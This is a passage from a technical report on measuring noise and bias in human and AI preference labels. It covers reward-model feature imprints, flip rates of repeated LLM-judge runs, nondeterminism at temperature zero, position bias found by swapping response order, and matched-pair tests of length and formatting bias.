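The researchers then predicted the choices from different groups of features. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that ignores the features and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Features | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness scores | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
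| Refusal and advice to seek care | 0.0002 |
| All of them | 0.731 |

Elhassan and colleagues say that surface features explain slightly more than safety does. But their surface features include clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness, and an incomplete medical answer can be a bad one. The surface features and safety scores also overlap heavily. Adding the surface features to the safety scores raises the fit by 0.18. This increase is an upper limit on what bias toward those features contributes only if the safety scores are accurate.

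The scores may be inaccurate, because a clinician who likes an answer may also rate it as more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found signs of this effect among crowdworkers, who marked more factual errors in a response when it answered a different question from the one asked, though they were told to judge facts in absolute terms. This effect would make choices and scores agree too often, which would hide label errors.

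The clinicians' preferred answers also tended to be longer. Across the dataset, 50% of accuracy ratings for long responses indicated a serious problem, compared with 24% for short ones. This suggests that length was not a good sign of accuracy. But models may write longer answers for difficult cases, so the figures don't show that the longer answer in a given pair was usually worse.

### SEAL

Some biases are easier to find in a reward model's scores than in the labels. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo mark 19 features in the responses of the HH dataset. They then fitted the scores of a reward model trained on that dataset:

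score = baseline for the pair + β₁ × feature 1 + β₂ × feature 2 + ...

They call each β a feature imprint. Training on HH raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, so the trained reward model scored a harmless response about two points higher than a harmful one with the same other features. Training also lowered the imprint of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, so eloquence still raised the score, but by less.

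Revel and colleagues also found that the trained reward model "resisted" the labels on 26% of pairs, scoring the rejected response higher. In a logistic regression, resistance was more likely when the rejected response had good features, such as harmlessness, or the chosen one had bad features, such as sexually explicit content. This resembles a regression that predicts label errors, but the outcome is disagreement between a label and a reward model, either of which could be wrong.

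GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts suggest that many of the disputed labels were wrong or doubtful. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on 86% of pairs where the reward model matched the label both before and after training on HH, and on 34% of pairs where the reward model matched it at neither stage. These rates must exclude the 73% of pairs in the dataset on which GPT-4 Turbo saw no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness, so many of the disputed labels may concern near-ties. The evidence is also partly circular, because both the features and the verdicts came from GPT-4 Turbo's marks.

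Revel and colleagues also used a small language model to rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style, and kept those whose helpfulness and harmlessness marks didn't change. When rewriting made the chosen response less positive in tone, the odds that the reward model stopped agreeing with the label rose by 13%. This is better evidence of a bias toward positive tone than the original regression, because the rewritten responses kept roughly the same meaning.

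### Discovering features automatically

All these analyses depend on someone thinking of the right features. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find them from the data with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each item with a few features from a longer list. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert both responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtract one list from the other, and train the autoencoder to rebuild the difference. It learns 32 features for each dataset and uses about four per pair.
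2. Have a language model read pairs in which a feature is strong and describe it in words, such as "uses emojis". Discard descriptions that don't match the feature on other pairs.
3. Estimate each feature's effect on the labels with a logistic regression that controls for the difference in word count.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The table shows how some of the features changed a response's chance of winning, in percentage points.

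| Dataset | Feature | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 |
| HH | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The effect of formatting remains after controlling for length. The labels alone can't reveal errors, because different groups of annotators favor different behavior. Chatbot Arena users vote against refusals, while HH crowdworkers prefer a refusal to help with violence or crime. Movva and colleagues treated the anti-refusal votes on harmful requests as mistakes, which was a decision about what the labels should reward. Relabeling those votes improved a reward model's safety score by 37% without reducing its overall performance.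 They had also removed most questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, where an error would have been easiest to establish.

Other methods produce similar descriptions. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns preference data into written principles and uses AI annotators to evaluate them. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) looks for features that help reconstruct the original texts. In HH, its strongest positive predictors included educational content and "clear, distinct sections". In a Reddit dataset, one predictor was "is longer and more detailed". This combines padding with useful detail, and a test for length bias needs to separate them.

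Results also vary with the data and the method. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that length, sentiment and politeness each have only limited influence on preferences, and that refusal alone introduces no strong bias. The large effect of refusals in Chatbot Arena may therefore be specific to its users and their requests.

Automatic discovery reduces the problem of missing features but doesn't remove it. Averaged over the seven datasets, the features that Movva and colleagues found predicted labels with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. The reward model must therefore have used regularities that the named features don't capture, and an analyst with only those features would have counted the effects of these regularities as noise.

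## Asking an AI judge the same question again

Researchers can measure an AI judge's noise directly, without naming any features of the responses, by sending it exactly the same input many times and counting how often the verdict changes. Fifty repeats are practical because each one is cheap and earlier repeats don't affect later ones.

### Why the verdict can change

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. If a judge must answer with only "A" or "B", and those tokens have scores s_A and s_B, then

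P(judge answers A) = σ((s_A − s_B) / T)

where T is the temperature. With a lead of one point, the judge answers A 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero it always takes the token with the higher score. Many judges write an explanation before the verdict, and then a different word early on can lead to a different argument and a different winner.

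If the judge answers with a single token and the provider reveals that token's probability, one call is enough to learn that the judge's answers would split 73 to 27. This shortcut doesn't work for a judge that explains itself first, because the answer's probability then reflects only the explanation it wrote in that call.

Even at temperature zero, the output of commercial services often isn't repeatable. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. In an extreme case, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Services process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quoted by Willison (2025), names the varying load on the servers as the main reason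 that outputs differ. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that these tiny numerical differences can change the chosen token when the top two scores are close, and the rest of the text may then differ too. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this because a seed controls only the sampling (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

Providers can remove this variation by giving up some throughput. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), an open model then gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. A later version by another team reduced the drop to about 34%.

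### Flip rate and disagreement rate

Studies use the term "flip rate" for two different quantities. Here, the flip rate is the share of runs that fall outside the majority verdict, and the disagreement rate is the chance that two runs give different verdicts. If a judge prefers A in 90% of runs, the flip rate is 10%, but two runs disagree

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

of the time. When flips are rare, the disagreement rate is nearly twice the flip rate. In ten actual runs that split 9 to 1, 9 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree, which is 20%. The figure is slightly above 18% because a run can't be paired with itself.

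### Ten runs at temperature zero

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested four judges on Google's cloud platform at temperature zero. The judges compared answers from ten models with those of a fixed GPT-4 version, on 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark and 805 from AlpacaEval 2. Each judge evaluated every comparison ten times, always with the GPT-4 answer first. The paper's "flip rates" are disagreement rates as this report defines them.

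| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard items that ever changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (main judge) | 4.94% | 5.29% | 39.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 34.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 39.8% |

The last column gives the disagreement rate for only the comparisons where the ten verdicts were not all the same. For the main judge, these were 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. If we instead counted individual runs that differed from the majority verdict, its flip rate over the whole benchmark would be roughly 3.3%.

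The figures near 40% depend heavily on the method, so they aren't a direct measure of how undecided each judge is on hard items. Because unanimous items are left out, the rate can't be below 20%, and even a 5–5 split gives only 56%. If every non-unanimous split were equally common, the rate would average 40.7% with ten runs and 50% with five. Ayyagari points out that the judges differ mainly in how often their answers vary at all.

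The noise mostly averaged out in the overall rankings. In each judge's re-runs, no model switched between beating GPT-4 and losing to it, and the judge's top-ranked model never changed. We would expect this with so many verdicts. At a disagreement rate of 4.94%, re-running the judge on 500 prompts should change a model's win rate with a standard deviation of only about 0.7 percentage points, compared with about two points for a new set of 500 prompts.

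Closely ranked models did change order between runs. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of the pairs of runs. The main judge's top three and top five never changed, but on AlpacaEval 2 it reversed the order of two Llama models in four of the ten runs. Their win rates were 39.6% and 39.3%, so their order was little evidence of which was better to begin with.

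Ayyagari lists as likely sources of the variation batch size, hardware differences and the routing of tokens inside some models, which can depend on other users' requests. The study did not isolate these causes, and the commercial service that ran the judges doesn't expose any of them. Ayyagari also didn't turn off caching, in which a service returns a stored answer instead of running the model again. Caching would make a judge look more consistent than it is, and if it was more common for Haiku, it could explain part of the 40-fold gap between Haiku and Sonnet 4.5. Running an open model on private hardware, with and without fixed-order routines, would show how much of the variation comes from batching.

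The paper treats the amount of noise as a property of the judge, but its pilot study suggests that other conditions matter as much. In the pilot, Haiku compared two similar Gemini models on 80 Arena-Hard prompts, and its disagreement rate was about 2.9%, more than 20 times its rate in the main study. The pilot pairs were probably closer in quality, and the pilot also let the judge write its verdict as free text instead of filling in a fixed form. We can't tell which of these differences raised the disagreement rate.

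### Fifty runs in random order

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used fewer pairs and more runs. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each judged 29 pairs of responses 50 times at temperature 1. One response in each pair came from GPT-4o-mini and the other from GPT-4o. The responses were closely matched, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges rated each one on its own.

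The mean flip rate, here the share of runs that disagreed with the majority, was 13.6%. The median was much lower, at 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. About a third of the pairs never flipped, while 28% had flip rates above 20%. One pair reached 56%, which was possible because the judges could also call a tie.

These figures include any position bias as well as sampling noise, because Yagubyan randomized the order of the responses across the 50 runs. A judge that always chose the first response would never change its verdict if the order were fixed, but in random order its choices would split almost evenly between the two responses, giving a flip rate of about 44% over 50 runs. Reporting the verdicts separately for each order would have separated noise from position bias in the 13.6%.

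Yagubyan also reports a significant position bias in GPT-4o-mini, because response A won the majority on 21 of the 29 pairs. The paper describes A as the response shown first, but also as always the response GPT-4o-mini wrote, and both can't be true if the order was random. If A means GPT-4o-mini's response, the effect of position largely cancels over 50 runs, and the 21 wins suggest that the judge preferred those responses, perhaps because they resembled its own writing. If A means whichever response came first, a judge that firmly preferred one response would appear to flip about half the time, and the flip rates would not measure consistency. The index can't isolate position bias under either reading.

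In a second experiment, with ten runs at temperature zero, the mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the computing infrastructure. If the order was random here too, position bias explains GPT-4.1-mini's flips equally well. Its verdict changed on only seven pairs, where the flip rate averaged about 33%, close to the average of about 38% expected over ten runs from a judge that followed position alone. A strong position bias seems unlikely in GPT-4o-mini, because with a flip rate of 2.8%, position could have decided only about two of the 29 pairs.

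### How many runs make a majority stable

Yagubyan estimated how often the majority verdict from a few runs would match the majority verdict from all 50. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time. Three runs were enough for 90%, and 11 for 95%.

Few pairs need exactly 11 runs, however. If a judge chooses between two responses and its runs are independent, the number required for a 95% chance of finding its usual verdict rises steeply with the flip rate:

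| Flip rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 |
| 20% | 7 |
| 30% | about 15 |
| 40% | about 65 |
| 45% | about 270 |

Yagubyan's results show the same pattern. On the 15 pairs with average flip rates of at least 10%, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%. A project can save money by running every pair a few times and adding runs only where the verdicts split. But there is little reason to pay for 270 runs on a pair with a 45% flip rate, because they would establish only that the judge leans slightly toward one response. Recording the 55–45 split or a tie would be more informative than recording a winner.

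A judge can also repeat a verdict several times and still change it in a later run. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, but even if ten runs all agree, the Wilson interval used earlier for gold items allows a flip rate of up to 28% on that pair. Averages over hundreds of pairs are much more precise, so a few runs per pair can measure a judge's overall noise well, though they are too few to show how stable its verdict is on any particular pair.

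### Verdicts that are consistently wrong

In the first section's model, a rater responds to Δ + b + ε, where Δ is the true difference in quality, b is bias and ε is noise. Running a judge again draws a new ε but leaves Δ and b unchanged. The majority verdict therefore shows whether Δ + b is positive or negative, and the flip rate shows how large that sum is compared with the noise. A judge may give the same verdict ten times and still be wrong, because b may outweigh Δ. An even split may mean that the responses are equally good, or that a bias toward the worse one cancels a real difference in quality.

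Yagubyan describes a 13.6% flip rate as about 14 incorrect outcomes in a 100-question benchmark. These outcomes differ from the judge's own majority verdict, which may itself be wrong, so the number of actual errors could be higher or lower.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) provides a rough check on how much error re-running the judge can remove. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open models judge whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles, then compared the verdicts with human labels. The table shows accuracy averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries.

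| Judge | One run | Majority of three | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

If all of Qwen 3's errors were independent and equally likely on every summary, a majority vote over three runs would be right about 89% of the time. The vote improved accuracy by only 1.2 points, so most of the errors must recur from run to run. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels.

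Turning off sampling did not improve accuracy. It fixes the judge's output on one of its possible verdicts, which isn't always the one it would give most often with sampling on. An error that would have varied between runs then repeats, so a retest can no longer identify it as noise. A low flip rate at temperature zero is therefore weak evidence of a judge's confidence in its verdict.

A bias can make a judge more consistent. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had AI judges compare correct and incorrect code, and ran each comparison twice with the same prompt and order. In one condition, they added a note saying that the first assistant had a confident tone and the second a hesitant one. The table shows the note's effect on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model, in the code-generation task.

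| | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both runs | 58.6% | 86.1% |
| Accuracy when the correct code came first | 61.0% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy when the correct code came second | 44.3% | 8.4% |

With the note, the judge chose the first response about 92% of the time, whether or not the code in that response was correct. A judge that ignored the code and chose the first response at that rate would repeat its verdict 85% of the time. The note's influence therefore explains nearly all of the judge's consistency.

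An AI judge's scores can also be repeatable but track human scores poorly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judges scored 300 responses three times each. One gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of responses and the other on 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. Both also scored higher than people did, by 23 and 10 points out of 100. If that difference were the same for every response, it would cancel out when comparing two responses, so the low correlations matter more for preference labels.

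Re-running a judge also doesn't show the effect of conditions that stay the same in every run, such as the wording of the prompt. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes may be chance, since each majority came from only 20 runs and some pairs were nearly even. The order of the responses is another such condition. A judge that favors one position can look consistent until someone swaps the responses.

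### Compared with people

Retests are harder to interpret with people than with an AI judge. A person who remembers their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes the second label less independent and hides some of the noise. Waiting longer reduces this problem but gives people time to change their minds. An AI judge has no memory of earlier runs, so its repeats can be independent if the service doesn't return cached answers, though the provider can still update the model between runs.

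Ayyagari's main judge gave the same verdict in about 95% of pairs of runs, compared with 68% for people in the chatbot memory study's retest. The gap probably reflects a real difference in noise, but the two studies used different material. A fair comparison would have people and AI judges label the same pairs twice. When Haldar and Hockenmaier tested Qwen 3 on MT-Bench, it gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of comparisons, but there are no repeated human labels to compare with that figure.

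## Swapping the order of the responses shown to an AI judge

The swap test checks for position bias by showing an AI judge the same pair of responses in both orders. A judge whose choice depends only on content should prefer the same response both times.

### What a single swap can show

If a judge's verdict changes when the responses are swapped, the new order may have caused the change, or the judge may have flipped at random. *LLMAdBench* had eight AI judges evaluate each pair once in each order and reports an average swap error of 31.40%. Random flips alone could produce a rate that high because, leaving ties aside, judges that ignored order but gave their usual verdict only 80% of the time would change 32% of their verdicts between the two orders.

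Random changes in the judge's choice after a swap favor the response shown first as often as the one shown second, so a clear imbalance over many pairs is evidence of position bias. But running the judge once in each order isn't enough to determine how many of the changes are noise, or which pairs the bias affects.

### Several runs in each order

Repeating the judge in both orders separates the two causes. For a given pair, let p be the probability that the judge picks response A when A comes first, and q the probability that it picks A when A comes second. Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), depending on the order. The average is

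disagreement within an order = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

A run from one order and a run from the other name different winners with probability

disagreement across orders = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

excess = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

The excess is zero if order makes no difference, however noisy the judge is. Suppose p is 0.9 and q is 0.3. Disagreement across orders is 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66, and disagreement within an order is 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30. The excess is 0.36, which is (0.9 − 0.3)². Someone who ran only the swap would see the verdict change 66% of the time, without knowing that repeating the same order would change it 30% of the time.

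Five runs in each order give 25 pairs to compare across orders and 10 pairs within each order. Squaring the difference between the two observed shares is simpler, but it overstates the effect because the shares contain sampling error. In the example, it would give 0.42 on average instead of 0.36. If the judge can also call a tie, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences between the two orders' shares for each of the three verdicts.

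Each order needs to be run more than once, because a judge's answer can change at random even when the order stays the same. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested a related effect in ten models that labeled movie reviews from "very negative" to "very positive". They compared how often a label changed when they ran the same prompt twice and when they reversed the numbering of the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 0% of its labels on the repeat and 10.5% after the reversal. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed 13.0% and 14.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Six of the ten models changed significantly more labels after the reversal than on the repeat.

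However, the repeats used only one numbering, which can hide an order effect. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.1, two runs with A first disagree half the time, and so do two runs in opposite orders. The comparison would show no excess disagreement, even though order matters.

### Separating preference from position

The same two probabilities also show how strongly the judge prefers A and how strongly it favors the first position. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.20 for 0.9 and −0.85 for 0.3. Half their sum is the preference for A, and half their difference is the effect of position:

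preference for A = (2.20 − 0.85) / 2 = 0.68

position effect = (2.20 + 0.85) / 2 = 1.52

Without the position effect, the judge would choose A with probability σ(0.68), or 66%. The calculation uses the Bradley-Terry model with an added term for order, an extension that *DIAL* (2026) traces to Davidson and Beaver (1977).

The log-odds are infinite when a judge picks the same response in every run, which happens often with only a few runs. One solution is to estimate a single position effect per judge from many pairs, as Zhang and colleagues did in *BayesJudge*. On summaries, they estimated −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative values favor the second response. Another solution is to use graded verdicts, as in *The Format is the Filter* (2026), which applies a similar split to a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better". This method needs only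 one run per order, but noise in either run then affects both halves of the split for that pair. It also assumes that the steps are evenly spaced.

### Two measures of position bias

Studies often report how often the first response wins, averaged over both orders and all pairs. They also report how often a swap changes the verdict. These measure different things:

first-place rate = ½ + average of (p − q) / 2

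excess disagreement = average of (p − q)²

Positive and negative effects cancel in the first formula but not in the second. Suppose that on half the pairs, a judge picks A with probability 0.9 when A is shown first and 0.3 when A is shown second, and that these probabilities are reversed on the other half. Its first-place rate is exactly 50% because it favors the first response on some pairs and the second on others, yet a swap changes 66% of its verdicts. Order can therefore affect verdicts even when the first-place rate is near 50%. A high rate of changed verdicts, however, may be partly or entirely due to noise.

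### From MT-Bench to repeated swaps

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published an early swap test. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice, then asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders.

| Judge | Consistent | Favored the first answer | Favored the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
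| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The remaining outputs had the wrong format. Noise can't plausibly explain such an imbalance. For GPT-4, the two kinds of inconsistency differ by 25 points. The other 10 points or so of inconsistency could be random flips or position effects in opposite directions. The test was also deliberately hard, because it compared two answers from the same model, which are often nearly tied.

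Part of the effect came from the assistants' names. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, and it favored the second answer more often than the first. It had apparently been favoring the name "Assistant A". An ordinary swap changes both a response's name and its position, so it can't separate their effects.

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 judges at temperature 1, using both repeated runs and swapped orders. It compared repetition stability, the average share of three identical runs that gave the most common verdict, with position consistency, the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the same response in both orders. Repetition stability is one minus the flip rate from the previous section, so the table shows both measures as rates of disagreement for four of the judges on MT-Bench.

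| Judge | Two runs in the same order disagree | Verdict changes after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 8% | 18% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 6% | 38% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | about 22% | 43% |

These figures support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that position bias in capable judges is not just random variation. Noise could account for about half of Claude 3 Haiku's changes but almost none of GPT-4o's. These proportions are approximate because the repeats covered only a small sample of the pairs.

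The direction of the bias depended on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly balanced on MT-Bench but favored the second response on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. GPT-4 very slightly favored the second response on MT-Bench and favored the first on DevBench. Combining tasks with opposite biases would make a judge look more balanced than it is on either.

Shi and colleagues also found that verdicts changed more often when the responses were close in quality. The log-odds model predicts this. With a position effect of 1.52, the excess is 0.41 for equally good responses and only 0.03 when the judge's preference for one of them is 3 points. But the study's measure of quality exaggerates the pattern. The study calculated the quality gap from the judges' own win rates and counted every inconsistent verdict as half a win for each side, so inconsistency shrinks the measured gap whatever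 the true gap is.

### Twenty-one judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) made the largest comparison so far in *Reliability without Validity*, collecting about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges. They define position bias as the distance between the first response's win rate and 0.5. On MT-Bench, it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model.

Two judges had test-retest agreement above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10. Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement of all the judges (0.992) and the largest bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had agreement of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. The researchers call this the consistency-bias paradox, but a retest that shows the responses in the same order can't detect position bias.

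The appendix also reports how often swapping the responses changed the verdict, which allows a rough comparison of verdict changes within and across orders. The table covers seven judges, and its second column is one minus the test-retest agreement. One caption describes that agreement as a chance-corrected coefficient, but the numbers match plain agreement between pairs of runs.

| Judge | Position bias | Verdict changed on a repeat | Verdict changed after a swap |
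|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.8% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 1.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 6.8% | 11.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 11.2% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 11.1% | 13.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 8.3% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 4.2% | 3.8% |

Qwen 3 8B and MiniMax M2.7 changed almost the same share of their verdicts after a swap, but for different reasons. Nearly all of Qwen's changes depended on the order, while random variation between repeated runs could account for more than half of MiniMax's. That leaves about 7 percentage points of MiniMax's changes unexplained by noise. Because its average bias toward either position is small, this remainder suggests that it favored the first response on some pairs and the second on others. For GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, noise could explain most of the changes.

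The position bias figures should be treated with caution. If a judge always picks a winner, swapping the responses must change at least twice as large a share of verdicts as its position bias. Qwen 3 8B's bias of 0.192 would then mean that at least 38% of verdicts change, but the paper reports 18.9%. Ties may explain the mismatch. Under the paper's definition, a judge with no position bias that called a tie on 38% of pairs would still score 0.19, because the first response would win only 31% of the time. The difference between 0.8% and 18.9% is therefore better evidence of Qwen's position bias than the 0.192 score.

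Order mattered more to most judges when the questions were harder. Swaps changed an average of 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, whose pairs have objectively correct answers. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of verdicts changed by swaps rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, while the share that changed on repeats rose only from 4.1% to 10.4%, so noise explains little of the increase. Swaps changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about 2% each. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the results may not apply to judges that reason at length.

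### Why temperature zero hides the size of the effect

Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature zero, which favors high repeatability. Apart from small numerical differences, the judge with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 would then always choose whichever response came first, so its verdict would change after every swap but never on a repeat.

If the judge's preference were 1.52 and its position effect 0.68, the probabilities would be 0.9 and 0.7. At temperature zero, it would choose A in both orders and pass both tests, even though position still affected it. A swap at temperature zero shows whether position outweighs preference on a given pair, but not by how much. On more evenly matched pairs, the same position effect could determine which response the judge chooses.

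### What averaging both orders repairs

Averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders removes the advantage of coming first. If two responses are equally good and the judge has no other reason to prefer either, each wins half the time. Assigning the order at random has the same effect over many pairs with half as many judgments, although position still decides some individual verdicts.

Averaging doesn't restore all of the judge's information about quality. In the example, the average of 0.9 and 0.3 is 60%, while the judge would choose A 66% of the time without the position effect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show that averaging weakens a judge's measured response to small quality differences by a factor of about

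1 − D²

where D is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good responses than the second. A judge that picks the first one 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so its averaged verdicts respond to quality only 36% as strongly as they would without the position effect. For 15 real judges, the predicted and observed losses had a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. In the extreme case, a judge that chose the first response more than 99% of the time, averaging leaves almost nothing to measure.

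Anyone estimating each judge's reliability can therefore mistake position bias for noise. When Liu and colleagues added a position term to a model of judge reliability, the set of three lowest-scoring judges changed on three of four datasets. The term also lowered the model's prediction loss on unseen verdicts by 14% to 23%.

Some of the benefit of running both orders may come from having more runs. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests this for judges that give scores, where the order of the score options in the prompt can matter. It compares ten runs in a fixed order with ten runs in balanced orders. Balancing clearly improved the correlation with human scores in 8 of 12 cases, mainly for the most biased judges, so averaging alone didn't explain the gain. Random orders did about as well as exactly balanced ones.

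Zheng and colleagues suggest a stricter rule: declare a tie whenever the judge's verdicts differ between the two orders. This discards weak preferences. The judge in the example would pick A in both orders 27% of the time and B in both orders 7% of the time, so 66% of cases would be ties. If the service reveals the judge's probabilities, averaging them across the two orders before choosing a verdict keeps the 60% preference for A. In Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, averages based on probabilities were more accurate than the single most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons, though these also included judges that scored one response at a time.

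The tie rule can also appear to make a judge worse. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, a separate study with the same short title, applied the rule to five judges on LLMBar, where one response is always clearly better, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points. But ties always count as wrong on this benchmark, while a single run is right half the time on average when the two orders disagree. This scoring alone would explain GPT-4o's 11.1-point drop if the rule turned 22% of its verdicts into ties. On MT-Bench, where people could also call ties, the rule raised agreement with human labels by 0.7 to 4.7 points.

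### Changing one feature at a time

A preference for length, style or anything else that moves with the response survives every swap and looks like quality.

To find such a bias, researchers use pairs that differ in only one feature and show each pair in both orders so that position can't explain the result. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rated the repetitive version better 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

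Soumik tested newer judges with several kinds of matched pairs. In one set, the same content appeared as plain prose and with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. In another, one answer was about 2.8 times as long but was meant to add no new facts. Each score below is the share of verdicts favoring the formatted or longer version minus the share favoring the other, so zero means no overall preference.

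| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Padded over original |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Applying the swap rule changed the markdown scores by at most 0.06, as we would expect for a preference that doesn't depend on position. Asking the judges to reason step by step helped more, lowering Claude Sonnet 4's score from 0.68 to 0.49.

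Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily an error. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. By that standard, most of the AI judges overvalue formatting, but the human sample is small.

The padding scores come from only 50 pairs. If the judges called few ties, each score has a margin of error of up to 0.28, and the negative ones could easily be due to chance. Soumik also cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length, and every judge preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. A judge that merely preferred longer answers would also pass this test, so its results are useful only alongside the padding scores.

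Norman and colleagues reached a different conclusion about length. They reported a correlation below 0.011 between length differences and verdicts for all 21 judges. But they used ordinary responses, in which length and quality vary together, so a judge that overvalued length could still show no correlation.

Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 and called it negligible, while Norman and colleagues reported 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both studies tested. Soumik's figure is probably lower because it comes from pairs of identical responses, and Zheng and colleagues had already found that judges call such pairs a tie. Similar but not identical responses are a better test of position bias.

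Another kind of test adds a comment about one of the responses without changing either response. In the study of code judges described in the previous section, Zhao and colleagues used twelve such cues, including claims that an answer followed expert advice or was a refined version of the other. Cues generally raised accuracy when they favored the correct code and lowered it when they favored the incorrect code. With a distracting note about formatting and trivia, a GPT-based judge's accuracy at comparing software tests fell from 77.46% to 62.51%. The notes always favored the first position, so averaging over both orders would largely cancel their effect. In practice, a label such as "refined version" would move with the response, so swapping wouldn't remove its effect.

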